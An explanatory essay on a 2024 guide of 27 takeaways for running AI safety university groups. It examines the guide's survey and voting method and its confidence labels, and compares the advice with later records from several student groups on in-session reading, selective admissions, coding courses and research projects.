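# Lessons from thirteen AI safety university groups: the 2024 post by Agustín Covarrubias and what later evidence shows

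## The post, its authors and how the opinions were gathered

An AI safety university group is a student-run club that teaches about risks from advanced AI and helps its members toward research or policy work on those risks. On 2 October 2024, Agustín Covarrubias and a co-author who goes by Ovic published "AI Safety University Organizing: Early Takeaways from Thirteen Groups", a guide to running such clubs written mainly for other organizers. It contains 27 recommendations, on topics ranging from where members should do their reading to how often a club should hold socials. The guide appeared on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them rank AI risk among the most pressing problems. Covarrubias also posted the guide the same day on LessWrong,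 a forum where many AI safety researchers write, under the username agucova.

### What a group does in a semester

At the start of term the organizers advertise at club fairs, over university mailing lists and sometimes with a guest talk. Then they take applications for an introductory fellowship, which is a weekly discussion course, not a paid post. It is usually a new member's first programme, and small cohorts meet with a facilitator for about six to eight weeks. Many groups base their syllabus on AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), a pair of curricula from the training organization BlueDot Impact. One covers alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the other covers governance. Members of some groups read the texts at home, while others read them during the meeting, known as in-session reading. The groups also hold socials and dinners alongside the course.

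Groups differ more in what they offer after the course. Some run paper reading groups or research projects, and some run coding courses modelled on ARENA (the AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) or MLAB (the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp), which teach machine learning intensively to people who want to do safety research. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* describes how the Georgia Tech organizers offer ARENA-based study groups and research projects to students who have finished the course. Each semester they also invite promising graduates of the course to become organizers, which gives the club the staff to do more the following term.

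Committed members eventually need opportunities that their campus can't provide. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for three-month remote projects that take 5 to 20 hours a week. MATS also matches people entering the field with research mentors, but requires a larger commitment. Kairos' *AI Safety Groups Resource Center*, a set of articles from the organization that now supports many of these clubs, places such opportunities in a rough funnel in which a student first meets some AI safety content, then takes a course, builds skills and credentials, does something like an internship, and finally finds a full-time job.

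People drop out all along this funnel, so organizers often talk about retention, a word they use in two ways. Attendance retention is the share of people starting a programme who are still attending at its end. Covarrubias and Ovic mean this when they recommend good food. When they argue that in-session reading increases retention because the text is fresh in everyone's mind, they mean remembering the material, which would need a different test.

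### Why organizers wanted advice

Covarrubias and Ovic put the number of groups at about 70, up from nearly zero a few years earlier. Many had spun out of effective altruism groups at the same universities. Individual clubs could also grow fast. In 2022, a weekly paper-reading group of about 15 students became two large student organizations in three months, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

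New organizers mostly copied the effective altruism clubs, since those had years of written advice behind them. In April 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that supports effective altruism groups around the world, wrote that AI safety groups had primarily followed the effective altruism model, and that early evidence showed some of its methods didn't carry over. Covarrubias had already named some of the differences in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (2023). AI safety groups have to provide technical training, they need very different ways of talking to the public, and the opportunities they point members toward change quickly. They also had few resources written for them, and no single organization was coordinating the early part of the talent pipeline. He planned to work closely with established groups to find out what worked and what didn't, and the 2024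 post looks like a product of that plan.

### From CEA to Kairos and Pathfinder

Covarrubias was AI Safety Group Support Lead at CEA and had earlier been a software engineer at the research organization Rethink Priorities. CEA already ran the Organiser Support Programme (OSP), which gives student organizers three weeks of mentoring before term. Many keep their mentor for the whole semester. CEA let AI safety organizers into OSP for two semesters as a pilot, then hired Covarrubias to turn the pilot into a separate organization.

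Covarrubias called the new version the Fieldbuilder Support Program, or FSP. In May 2024 he and CEA colleagues invited applications to OSP and FSP together. CEA later reported that FSP's first independent round accepted 35 applicants from 31 groups. CEA said it gave up the programme to concentrate on groups devoted to effective altruism's general principles. It had also argued in April that AI safety groups have no inherent tie to effective altruism, so a separate body could reach organizers who would never have come to CEA.

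That body was Kairos, which Covarrubias and Neav Topaz announced on 25 October 2024, three weeks after the post came out, so the post did not first appear as a Kairos publication. The organization was probably already taking shape, because Kairos (2026) dates its founding to the middle of 2024, about when Covarrubias and Ovic were collecting their material. At its launch, Kairos took over SPAR and FSP, which was by then in its second round.

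Money for the groups still came from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded organizers through its University Organizer Fellowship. In July 2025 it closed that programme and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. It stressed that it still thought student groups were extremely valuable, but it had been trying to hand off its small-grant programmes where it could, and it thought organizers did better with more active support than it had been giving them.

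Kairos combined funding and mentoring in one programme, the Pathfinder Fellowship, which replaced both FSP and the Open Philanthropy scheme. Under the terms Kairos published on 22 July 2025, each group gets an initial $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget the organizers draft with their mentor. Some graduate students can also get a stipend for their time. Groups that want money without mentoring can apply for a separate grant. Kairos expected admission standards and funding levels to stay about the same, so the main changes were in who ran the scheme and how closely they worked with the students. Kairos reported in 2026 that the programme had grown to more than 100 organizers a semester.

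From late 2024, one of the post's authors was co-directing the organization that mentors new groups, so the advice could easily reach them. If a club founded in 2025 reads in session and screens its applicants, its organizers may have found for themselves that this works, or a mentor may have told them to do it, so the club's practices may not be independent evidence for the advice.

### The three stages

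Covarrubias and Ovic gathered opinions over one summer. In June 2024 they held a virtual meeting with 13 organizers and prospective organizers from nine universities. (The thirteen in the title refers to all the groups that took part at any stage, not to these 13 people.) Attendees discussed what AI safety groups are for, in particular how a group's activities are supposed to lead to a safer outcome, and how groups could best share what they knew.

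The first idea was for several organizers to write a joint guide, but the authors dropped it because they worried about knowledge cascades, in which people repeat one another's views until an opinion looks better supported than it is. Suppose one respected organizer writes early in a shared draft that fellowships should be selective. The next four people, who have no strong view, leave the sentence alone or add a supporting remark. A reader then sees five groups in agreement, though only one based the claim on experience. If each group writes its own account before seeing the others', their agreement is stronger evidence.

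In the second stage, over the following two months, the authors asked organizers at 11 universities for retrospectives, which were written accounts of what each group had done and how it went. They received seven, each meant to be about two pages long. The authors provided prompts about the group's purpose, structure, advertising, activities, dealings with other clubs and outside support, and asked directly which activities had flopped. They did not ask for figures, such as how many people finished a fellowship or what members did after graduating. Since there were seven documents for thirteen groups, at least six groups contributed only through meetings or the vote.

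The third stage took place in August at OASIS 3.0, part of a series of workshops for AI safety group organizers. The first workshop, in February 2023, was a small retreat in Berkeley run by the AI safety research centre Constellation, and the January 2025 edition was a three-day event in the same city, according to *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*. Covarrubias and Ovic had used the retrospectives to draw up 21 claims about organizing. About 15 organizers voted for or against each claim and, separately, on whether they wanted to discuss it. Participants then discussed eight, mostly the controversial ones.

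Voting before talking was sensible for the same reason that separate retrospectives were, but it couldn't make the opinions fully independent. Some participants had already compared notes in June, many groups had inherited their methods from effective altruism clubs, and most used much the same curriculum. Claims that nearly everyone accepted got the least scrutiny in the discussion, which focused on contested ones. Participants voted as individuals, so a club that sent two organizers could count twice.

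### The confidence labels

Of the post's 27 takeaways, twelve are labelled Very Confident, eight Confident and seven Uncertain. The labels are spread unevenly across the post's six topics.

| Topic | Very Confident | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (courses, research, training) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Recruitment | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Outreach | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Collaborations | 2 | 0 | 1 |
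| Community building | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Group strategy | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 7 |

More than half of the Uncertain labels are on programming, meaning what the groups teach. Organizers were more certain about how to advertise and how often to hold socials than about how long the introductory course should be or whether a group should run research projects.

Covarrubias and Ovic give no rule for assigning the labels, which don't simply follow the vote. Four of the twelve Very Confident takeaways match no claim on the ballot: that mass emails work well, that graduate students are hard to engage, that time management is crucial, and that a programme's success depends a lot on the school. These four must rest on the retrospectives and on conversation. A label is best read as the authors' overall judgement of how firmly organizers held a view.

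The heading of a takeaway labeled "Uncertain" is sometimes a claim that most voters rejected, such as the advice to select fellows for talent over motivation, though the label can sound like weak endorsement. A new organizer who skims the headings and follows all 27 would in a few cases do the opposite of what the people at OASIS recommended.

### How far the method reaches

Covarrubias and Ovic call the takeaways "rough early guesses", point out that most groups have not existed for long, and ask readers not to treat the list as proven best practice. This caution is about right for the method, which can show what a set of active organizers believed in the summer of 2024 and where they disagreed, but not that a tactic works. A record of those opinions is still useful to a new organizer with nobody to ask.

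The post gives advice on food but reports no randomized comparison to test it, and no attendance or career figures that would allow a rougher one. Organizers who serve dinner may well keep more of their members to the last week, but they may also have bigger budgets and more free time, or work on a campus where students join clubs readily. A group could separate these explanations by randomly assigning applicants to cohorts with and without dinner and counting who was still coming at the end.

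Career figures alone would not settle the matter either, because students who apply to an AI safety club are already interested in AI safety, and some would have entered the field without the club. A funder or organizer would want to know the group's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what its members did and what they would have done without it.

The organizers chose to attend and to write, and Covarrubias and Ovic describe their groups as among the world's top ones. A club that had folded by June 2024 had nobody to send to the meeting. Clubs do fold, or at least lose much of their organizers' knowledge, and CEA describes incomplete handover between student leaders as a common problem that regularly hinders university groups. If the failed groups were also selective and held weekly socials, those habits would not explain why the others survived, and opinions gathered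 this way could not show whether they did.

The missing groups matter more for some claims than for others. Organizers can see directly when half the room hasn't done the reading, and failed groups are unlikely to have had more diligent members. Complaints that graduate students are hard to attract are believable for the same reason. The claim that selective admission produces better cohorts has weaker support because it is causal, and the organizers making it had mostly seen the people they admitted, not those they turned away.

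## What the organizers agreed and disagreed on

Everyone who voted at OASIS 3.0 agreed with four of the 21 claims: that groups should hold socials every week or two, collaborate with a campus AI club if there is one, and have a selective membership with its own events, and that talks by good guests improve a group's image on campus. Most of the other claims met some opposition. The table gives the main votes and the label Covarrubias and Ovic gave the closest of their 27 takeaways. The takeaway sometimes differs from the claim on the ballot.

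| Claim on the ballot, shortened | Agree | Disagree | Label on closest takeaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members should do the readings in session | 9 | 2 | Very Confident |
| Introductory courses should be selective (say, admit under half) | 9 | 2 | Very Confident |
| Advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 | Very Confident |
| Groups should try to collaborate with a campus AI ethics club | 8 | 0.5 | Very Confident |
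| Most groups do too little outreach to faculty | 8 | 3 | Very Confident |
| Research projects are generally good after the introductory course | 7 | 5 | Uncertain |
| Groups shouldn't change the AISF curriculum too much | 6.5 | 6 | Confident |
| Newcomers should start with something shorter than a fellowship | 5 | 2 | Uncertain |
| ARENA-style courses take too much commitment to be worth running | 3.5 | 5 | Uncertain |
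| Co-hosting socials or coworking with the effective altruism club is fine | 3.5 | 9 | Uncertain |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, including being "~doomy" | 3.5 | 8 | None |
| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 | Uncertain |
| Even introductory courses should have hands-on content | 2.5 | 7 | Uncertain |

About 15 organizers took part, but the vote totals in the table range from 7 on the shorter first programme to 12.5 on co-hosting. Covarrubias and Ovic don't explain who abstained or why, nor do they explain the half votes, which may have come from people who half agreed. For one claim outside the table, that members should be able to propose papers for a reading group, they record 3 votes against and a question mark for the number in favour.

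The missing votes matter mostly for the close results. If there were exactly 15 voters and every abstainer had joined the losing side, in-session reading would still have won and selecting for talent would still have lost, both by 9 to 6. The 5 to 2 vote for a shorter first programme could have become a 10 to 5 defeat.

### The introductory course

The post's most distinctive advice is probably to do the reading during meetings. Covarrubias and Ovic found that a large portion of groups, perhaps most, still assigned it as homework, but that the organizers with the strongest opinions favoured in-session reading. One reason is that many participants don't read thoroughly at home. Another is that a text is easier to recall and discuss just after reading it. Everyone also knows that the others have read the same thing, so the facilitator doesn't have to start with a summary. Nobody at OASIS asked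 to discuss the claim, and the post doesn't record why two people voted against it.

The main drawback is the time it takes. The Harvard and MIT groups were already arguing for this format in 2022, and *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how they expanded a curriculum of seven 90-minute meetings into ten two-hour ones. That raised the total from 10.5 hours to 20, and each meeting needs a room and a facilitator. The organizers had heard concerns that long meetings would tire people out, but didn't see this happen, possibly because participants kept switching between reading and talking.

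The two groups later shortened the course to eight two-hour meetings. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, which presents that version, describes a problem missing from the 2024 post, which is that the others have to wait for slow readers. One of the organizers wrote a guide for facilitators with suggested discussion times and advice on which readings to cut. They did not know whether the format would work online. BlueDot Impact, whose courses are fully online, still pairs two to three hours of weekly reading with a separate two-hour discussion. That much reading would fill a two-hour meeting, so a group that reads in session has to assign less. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has kept the in-person approach, with no work outside the weekly meetings.

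Covarrubias and Ovic also advise organizers to print the texts (Confident), because people can write on paper and are more easily distracted on a laptop or phone. They recommend putting substantial effort into participants' experience of the course (Confident), mostly through food, printed readings and smooth logistics, to encourage attendance.

Most organizers thought the AISF curricula were a strong base for a syllabus (Confident), but they split 6.5 to 6 on whether groups should avoid changing them much. These results are compatible, since a group can start from a good curriculum and still replace half the readings. The curricula have since changed. BlueDot Impact folded its separate AI Safety Fundamentals site into its main one, according to its *Course website consolidation*. It now offers courses called AGI Strategy, Frontier AI Governance and Technical AI Safety. Most of its courses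 run for five weeks part-time or five days full-time.

The post puts the best course length for most groups at around seven weeks, but marks this Uncertain. A course of that length gives members a decent grounding in their first semester, and most groups already run one. The argument for a shorter course is that many students drop out, so organizers spend weeks of effort on people who were never going to stay. Some groups run a course of three to five weeks and then offer other activities, and others split the course in two.

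The 5 to 2 vote was on a proposal that a newcomer's first contact should be a shorter introductory experience instead of a fellowship. Someone could vote for that and still agree with the recommendation of a seven-week course, as long as the course came later. Even so, the people who voted had more doubts about opening with a full fellowship than the heading suggests, and seven wanted to discuss it. University groups have mostly kept the longer format. AISST, the Harvard group, offered a seven-week policy course and an eight-week technical one in summer 2025, and MIT's 2026 course also runs for eight weeks.

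The heading and the vote differ more on coding exercises and other hands-on work. Covarrubias and Ovic write in their heading that hands-on content is beneficial in introductory programmes, especially technical ones. The related ballot claim, that *even* introductory fellowships should have such content, with participants writing code as well as reading papers, lost 2.5 to 7. That claim is stronger than the heading, and an organizer who likes coding exercises in a technical cohort might well vote against requiring them everywhere. But a reader who saw only the heading would probably guess that most organizers were in favour, when most of those who voted were not in favour.

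Supporters thought practical work would attract "doers" and balance out the conceptual discussion. Some organizers objected that few participants finish coding notebooks at home. The organizers generally agreed that a group could also attract doers by building a reputation for getting things done, for instance by showing members' projects on its website. The introductory course would then matter less as an advertisement. Opening with several weeks on safety also has the advantage that students who only want to learn machine learning can leave before the group has spent much effort training them.

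### Coding courses and research

The post also marks as Uncertain the takeaway that "Advanced upskilling programs like MLAB/ARENA aren't well suited for university groups." Organizers rejected the ballot version 5 to 3.5, but that version said such courses demand too much commitment from students and are *therefore* not worth running. An organizer who thought the courses were a bad idea because nobody in the club could teach them could reasonably have voted no. With that wording and only 8.5 votes, the result is weak evidence about whether a group should run one.

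ARENA itself is demanding. It scheduled its ninth round in person from 5 October to 6 November 2026, during many universities' autumn term, with only the first week optional. A student club has to fit the same kind of material around classes. Organizers worried about this because many groups already struggled to keep people attending. They agreed more on how to run such a course than on whether to run one, and voted 6 to 2 for a few long, intense sessions over short weekly ones. Many also agreed that a group should only run one if an organizer is skilled enough to help participants debug their code.

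Organizers voted 7 to 5 in favor of research projects as a general activity for people who have finished the introductory course. The post's takeaway, marked Uncertain, is more cautious than the claim they voted on, recommending projects only "when there are good mentors around". Groups that had tried in-house research reported mixed success at best. Some organizers argued that a club without highly skilled graduate students has no special advantage in teaching basic research skills, and that undergraduates can often get a better first research experience from their university.

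In a 2022 reply to a question under the *Update*, one of the organizers warned that poorly mentored projects can also do harm by frustrating students and putting them off AI safety altogether, and recommended that a group without experienced mentors teach machine learning skills instead. Two years later, the organizers at OASIS were unsure about that alternative too, which leaves a group that lacks both mentors and good programmers with little to offer its advanced members.

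The organizers agreed that groups should refer members to outside programmes such as SPAR, MATS and MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students), so that they can spend their own time on things that only work locally. MARS, a volunteer-based programme run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, started its 2025 round with a week in Cambridge, England, and continued remotely until late September, at roughly 8 to 15 or more hours a week. Few student clubs could arrange a similar programme themselves. Referral helps the strongest students most, because members have to be admitted.

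### Choosing members

Organizers voted 9 to 2 for selective admissions to the introductory course, for example an acceptance rate under 50%. Covarrubias and Ovic mark this Very Confident because it can raise the quality of the cohorts if enough people apply. In discussion, though, organizers preferred to set a threshold for qualities such as skills and motivation, and admit everyone who passes it. If a group has 20 applicants and all of them are good, a threshold lets in all 20, whereas an acceptance rate under 50% turns away more than half. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* also lists a high admissions bar, good facilitators and smooth operations among the things that seemed important at Harvard, so it's hard to tell how much the bar itself contributed.

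An application that takes at least 15 minutes is worth having even for a group that rejects nobody (Confident). People who aren't very motivated won't finish the form, and they are the ones most likely to drop out later. But some busy students won't finish it either, and the post doesn't estimate how many.

The most contested question was what groups should select for, which everyone wanted to discuss. In a heading marked Uncertain, the post advises groups to select "primarily for talent, not motivation", but organizers rejected nearly the same claim by 9 to 3. The ballot added an example, that a technical fellowship shouldn't accept a highly motivated student with no experience in computer science or machine learning, and some of the nine may have been voting against that strict rule. Still, this is the clearest case of most voters opposing a heading.

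Some groups also only took students in at least their third year who had already done a machine learning course, while others stayed fairly open. But the organizers agreed on making exceptions for particularly exciting people. Their support for a long application form is consistent with how they voted, since such a form mostly tests motivation.

Covarrubias and Ovic also advise groups to run separate activities for different audiences (Confident), which makes the choice less stark. For instance, a group can split its introductory course by how much machine learning people know, so that a keen beginner can join without slowing down someone who already trains models.

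Organizers found graduate students the hardest audience to attract (Very Confident), especially if the club has none already. Some suggested offering them a role as a leader or mentor, such as running a reading group or research team, or inviting them to talk about their own work. A PhD student has little reason to take an introductory course but might like to teach one, and would also supply some of the expertise that research projects and coding courses need.

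### Advertising and faculty

The post recommends mailing lists and mass emails wherever the university allows them (Very Confident), without much explanation. According to the *Update*, the Harvard and MIT organizers advertised through the mailing lists and Slack channels of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, rewrote the message for each audience, and asked well-connected students to recommend the programmes directly to friends.

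Organizers voted 9 to 0.5 for explicitly mentioning catastrophic risk in advertising. They thought groups had a lot of freedom in the wording, and that "risks from advanced AI" would do as well as "existential risks". But they voted 8 to 3.5 against being "as truthful as possible" in outreach, "including being ~doomy". Because this claim combined truthfulness with gloom, the vote doesn't show that eight organizers opposed honesty. Someone who believes in telling the truth but thinks gloom puts students off, or who isn't gloomy about AI, couldn't vote for only the first half. Eight people wanted to discuss the claim, but none of the 27 takeaways deals with it.

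A group can be open about the risk without making it the main pitch. The Harvard and MIT organizers took this approach, which is compatible with both votes. They presented their programmes mainly as a way into unusual and interesting technical problems that are also extremely important, and left more of the discussion of what AI might do to humanity for the course and social events.

Talks and panels get an Uncertain label because organizers disagreed about whether talks are a good way to recruit for fellowships at the start of the semester, voting only 6 to 4 in favor. All of them thought that talks with high-quality guests improve how the campus sees a group, and they voted 6.5 to 1 that talks motivate existing members. Some organizers added that a talk can make AI safety a more acceptable subject on campus, which helps when a group wants professors to take it seriously.

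The post labels as Very Confident the claim that most large groups don't do enough outreach to faculty, but gives no reasons. The version put to a vote covered most groups, whatever their size, and passed 8 to 3, with seven people asking to discuss it. *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be*, an organizer's notes on choosing between an EA club and an AI safety club, gives a reason for caution. It says professors may well be interested because AI safety is a hot topic, but the organizer needs to know the subject very well to make a good impression, and students who don't could damage the field's credibility. A new group might therefore want to wait until it has someone who knows the subject well enough to discuss it with professors.

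### Keeping members

Good food helps retention across many kinds of programme (Confident), and organizers agreed that dinner often suits an evening course. They also agreed that groups should hold socials every week or two if they have the capacity (Very Confident).

Organizers voted unanimously that groups should be selective about members, give them exclusive events, and "kick members out when they have been inactive". Covarrubias and Ovic included the first two recommendations in their takeaway, which they labeled Very Confident, but left out removing inactive members. Organizers reserved things like retreats, reading groups, research projects and some socials for members, and often treated finishing the introductory course as the minimum for joining. Some clubs accept practically every graduate of the course who applies, while others choose among them.

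Part of the difference comes from campus culture. An exclusive club attracts people on some campuses and puts them off on others, so groups tried not to be much more selective than the clubs around them. Covarrubias and Ovic list as a separate takeaway, rated Very Confident, that factors specific to the school play a significant role in how well a programme works. This is sensible, but it weakens several of their other takeaways. If selectivity helps at one university and hurts at another, a 9 to 2 vote among organizers at one workshop is a poor guide for a new organizer somewhere else.

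Members also need to hear about jobs and programmes, so the post recommends a Slack or Discord channel for opportunities and a monthly newsletter (Confident). Both take little effort and serve one of a group's main purposes, directing students into useful positions.

The same few people have to run all these activities. Most organizers strongly agreed that a small number of well-run programmes is better than a larger number with less support (Very Confident), and a group that follows this advice can't do everything on the list. The post doesn't rank the takeaways by how much work they need. The last takeaway is that succession planning is a significant challenge (Confident), but the post offers no method for handling it, even though any club that lasts has to replace all its student organizers every few years as they graduate.

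### Working with other clubs

All the organizers thought collaborating with other student groups was beneficial (Very Confident), though some worried about reputation. A partner known for lacking rigour can make an AI safety group look worse, and a group that takes on too much or communicates badly may get negative press.

Organizers favored collaborating with an AI ethics club by 8 to 0.5 (Very Confident). The two clubs could promote each other's events, share socials or host speakers together. Organizers were wary of anything that would strongly dilute the group's focus, such as a joint introductory course. Unlike a shared social, a shared syllabus would have to drop some of the material on catastrophic risk to make room for the other club's topics.

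The organizers were much less willing to share socials with effective altruism clubs. They voted 9 to 3.5 against the claim that co-hosting socials or coworking sessions is fine. The post's corresponding takeaway is that AI safety groups should "actively distance themselves" from effective altruism groups, which it marks as Uncertain. That label understates a fairly clear majority, but the takeaway also goes further than the vote, because a club can hold its own socials without trying to distance itself.

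One argument against mixing AI safety and effective altruism clubs is that it may put some students off. A student curious about AI safety may avoid a group that looks like part of effective altruism, and a student interested in global poverty may avoid an effective altruism club that seems to be all about AI. Some organizers also feared that effective altruism's reputation would harm AI safety's. The arguments for mixing are that the clubs can help motivate each other's members and that they often share organizers, who would otherwise have to run two sets of events. One suggested compromise was to hold only occasional joint events, so that each community develops independently.

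A more basic question is whether a capable organizer should run an AI safety group or an effective altruism group. *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, by someone who had helped run both kinds, argues that building the AI safety field generally does more good, for people who could do either well. *Where on the continuum* gives reasons to hesitate. When it was written, the successful AI safety groups were about a year old, sat at top universities and had unusually large resources, so their success might not last or spread. Effective altruism groups had a longer record and also produced people who went into AI safety. The author suspected that careful reasoning is a less natural part of an AI safety group, and that teaching students about powerful AI could lead some of them to help build it faster. Both positions depend on what the organizer would be good at, so they differ less than they seem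 to.

Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* restricts the programme to groups focused on AI safety or policy and refers effective altruism groups to CEA. A student who runs both kinds of group now has to apply to two organizations for support.

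## What groups' own records show about the advice

Covarrubias and Ovic asked for feedback, but the post drew little public discussion. An organizer of an effective altruism group thanked them and said they were forwarding the guide to a friend who ran an AI safety group. Someone who had recently helped start a group at the University of Buenos Aires, where two things had gone differently, left a longer comment.

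Most participants there read the material before class, but almost nobody did the exercises. The organizers started splitting the class at the beginning of each session, so people who had completed the material could go straight to open questions while the others got a brief summary. The organizers had played down catastrophic risk at first, although nearly everyone who voted on this at OASIS wanted groups to mention it openly. Participants reached the heavier topics gradually, through the readings. One regular, a physics professor, had come to learn about reducing bias in her research and found that the field was much broader.

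The Buenos Aires organizers seem to have kept home reading. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), apparently the same group under a later name, expects participants to spend two to three hours on BlueDot Impact's alignment course before each two-and-a-half-hour Friday meeting. Nine sessions cover concepts and four are for a personal project. To earn a certificate, participants must attend seven of the nine concept sessions and finish the project. The certificate may give them a reason to prepare, but it's hard to tell without completion figures.

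Other groups have published retrospectives with figures. All are self-reports by people who ran the programmes, and no group compared its method with an alternative on similar students. The retrospectives can show that a piece of advice is workable, and they sometimes give a reason to doubt it.

### Reading during the meeting

The AI safety group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver had participants read during meetings and gave them no work to do in between. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by the group's two founders, Lucy and Josh, describes weekly two-hour meetings in 2024–25, with about an hour of silent reading, about an hour of discussion, and dinner. Participants met in groups of six to eight. The founders thought attendance held up well compared with what they had heard from other groups, but they weren't sure why. Their one guess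 was the free food, which few UBC clubs offer, and they didn't credit the reading format.

They also replaced the usual mix of articles with a textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, because its chapters are fairly consistent in difficulty. A syllabus that puts a simple blog post before a technical paper can bore some students and confuse others. A couple of participants would still have preferred a variety of authors.

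Georgia Tech's experience supports the complaint about homework. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that participants often didn't do the required reading, and that many stopped reading or attending. The organizers are considering moving the reading back into longer sessions, which they say other organizers have recommended. They haven't yet reported whether this helps, and the recommendation may come from the same circle that voted at OASIS.

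AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, chose the same format for its eight-week course in spring 2026. Each meeting mixes reading and discussion for one and a half to two hours, with dinner, and participants aren't expected to read outside it. The syllabus is evidence that the organizers like this format, but it doesn't show whether the format works.

An older case suggests that reading during meetings isn't enough to keep people coming. In 2022, the Harvard and MIT groups read in their meetings, served food and turned many applicants away, but only about 60 of roughly 130 participants were still attending late in the semester, according to the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. The organizers noticed that the technical material participants liked best came in weeks seven and eight, after many had left. A group with the same problem could try changing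 the order of the readings as well as where people do them.

### Admission and attendance

Georgia Tech has the most detailed admissions record, which covers two semesters with very different acceptance rates.

| Georgia Tech course, 2025–26 | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Policy, autumn | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
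| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | 78% |

Both autumn courses, but neither spring course, had an acceptance rate under 50%, the standard most voters endorsed at OASIS. Khire and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of autumn applications. They don't recommend the lower rate. They consider selection noisy and had no room for several great applicants in the autumn, so they advise groups with promising applicants to run more cohorts. This advice fits the threshold that organizers preferred in discussion at OASIS, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim in the heading that selectivity is generally beneficial.

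Comparing attendance in the selective semester with attendance in the fairly open one could have provided a rough test, but the published figures cover the whole year. Technical cohorts ended at about 50% of their starting size and policy cohorts at about 85%. Separate figures for each semester would still have been hard to interpret, because about half of the technical participants were online in autumn and about a quarter in spring.

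Over the year, Georgia Tech's policy course accepted 36% of its applicants and its technical course 53%. The more selective course kept more of its people, as the advice would predict, but the courses also differed in subject and students. Harvard and MIT saw a similar gap in 2022, when 14 of 15 participants stayed in their governance courses, so policy courses may simply be easier to stay in. Online teaching doesn't explain Georgia Tech's gap, since the policy course had the larger online share. The organizers nonetheless plan to favour in-person cohorts, where they find it easier to keep people engaged.

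They also suggest starting technical cohorts with 10 to 12 people and policy cohorts with six to eight to allow for dropout, since discussions seem to work best with five or six.

The best figures on nearly open admission come from AIS Collab Germany, a national programme for students and professionals that ran mostly online. In winter 2023 it had 118 applicants and confirmed over 95% of them, but 55 never came to a session. Weekly attendance fell from about 90% to 40%. In summer 2024 it accepted 82 of 83 applicants, 60 of whom came at least once, and attendance fell from about 78% to 48%. Participants prepared at home, and the few who answered the survey reported spending more than two hours a week on it.

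The no-shows are a fairly good reason to use the 15-minute application form. The case for rejecting half the applicants is weaker. Among people who came at least once, 30 of 63 completed the winter course and 38 of 60 completed the summer one, rates similar to or slightly better than that of Georgia Tech's technical course. The comparison is rough because the two programmes count completion differently, but it doesn't suggest that Georgia Tech's stricter admissions led more people to finish.

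Organizers may also want course participants to become engaged members of the group. In 2024–25, Georgia Tech ran 16 cohorts of six to eight people. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* estimates that fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members, while over 90% of the engaged members and organizers had taken the course. If nobody can tell at the application stage who will become engaged, turning applicants away risks losing future members.

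### Coding courses

Georgia Tech's organizers tried ARENA-style study groups but were disappointed enough to close the programme. The first groups began in March 2025 with eight people, and online attendance was a constant problem. About 40 people eventually took part, and only two still work with the group. That isn't a completion rate, since someone could have learned a lot and then left. Participants were supposed to hold one another accountable, and organizers gave mentorship on request. Khire and colleagues concluded that such a demanding curriculum can't be run with so little contact.

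UBC's version went better, at least in attendance. It had 26 applicants for 15 places and met on Thursdays from 5 to 9 pm for seven weeks, with dinner. The organizers had expected many people to leave, but few did. The facilitator, a computer science PhD student who had been through MATS, attributed this mostly to luck and thought the food was probably the most important factor. He had also let people arrive late or leave early.

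But participants at UBC got only halfway through Chapter 0, the first chapter of ARENA. The facilitator believed that other university groups spent eight hours a week instead of four and averaged about halfway through Chapter 1. He would have preferred eight hours on a Saturday or Sunday, because students arrived on Thursday evenings tired from lectures. The course was slow even though it met both of the conditions many organizers had agreed on at OASIS, long sessions and a skilled helper.

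A bootcamp in Finland gives an idea of how much effort it takes to cover the material properly. It wasn't a student club, and it accepted applications from around the world. According to *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, its two organizers cut about 80 applicants to 25, then gave those 25 an interview and an hour-long coding test. The final cohort of 12 spent five weeks on ARENA remotely and one week together in Finland, and the programme ended with ten project presentations. About half the participants studied full-time and covered the whole curriculum. The teacher was online for three or four hours a day and regularly checked on people who were falling behind, which few student organizers could do during term.

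Georgia Tech now runs self-contained two- or three-hour workshops instead, each on a single topic. One on AI security drew 22 people from the introductory course. The organizers say the workshops achieve similar results for motivated people with far fewer resources, though they give no measurements. A workshop can't teach as much as a course, but it doesn't rely on people returning the next week.

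### Research projects

The post's cautious view that research projects are worthwhile when good mentors are available looks about right. At Georgia Tech, organizers supplied ideas, sorted people into teams and acted as mentors themselves. They expect two of six such projects to produce publishable work, and both took far longer than planned. Participants and managers blamed a lack of time. The organizers also think the setup made it too easy for people to sign up and then slack off.

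They then asked graduates of the course to choose mentors from SPAR's project list, propose follow-up work and try it for a week or two. They also offered to help graduates contact outside mentors, but nobody went on to pursue a project independently. Few people took part in UBC's project sprints. Nobody did the optional project during reading break, and two people came to a small hackathon, which had no mentors and took place the week before final exams.

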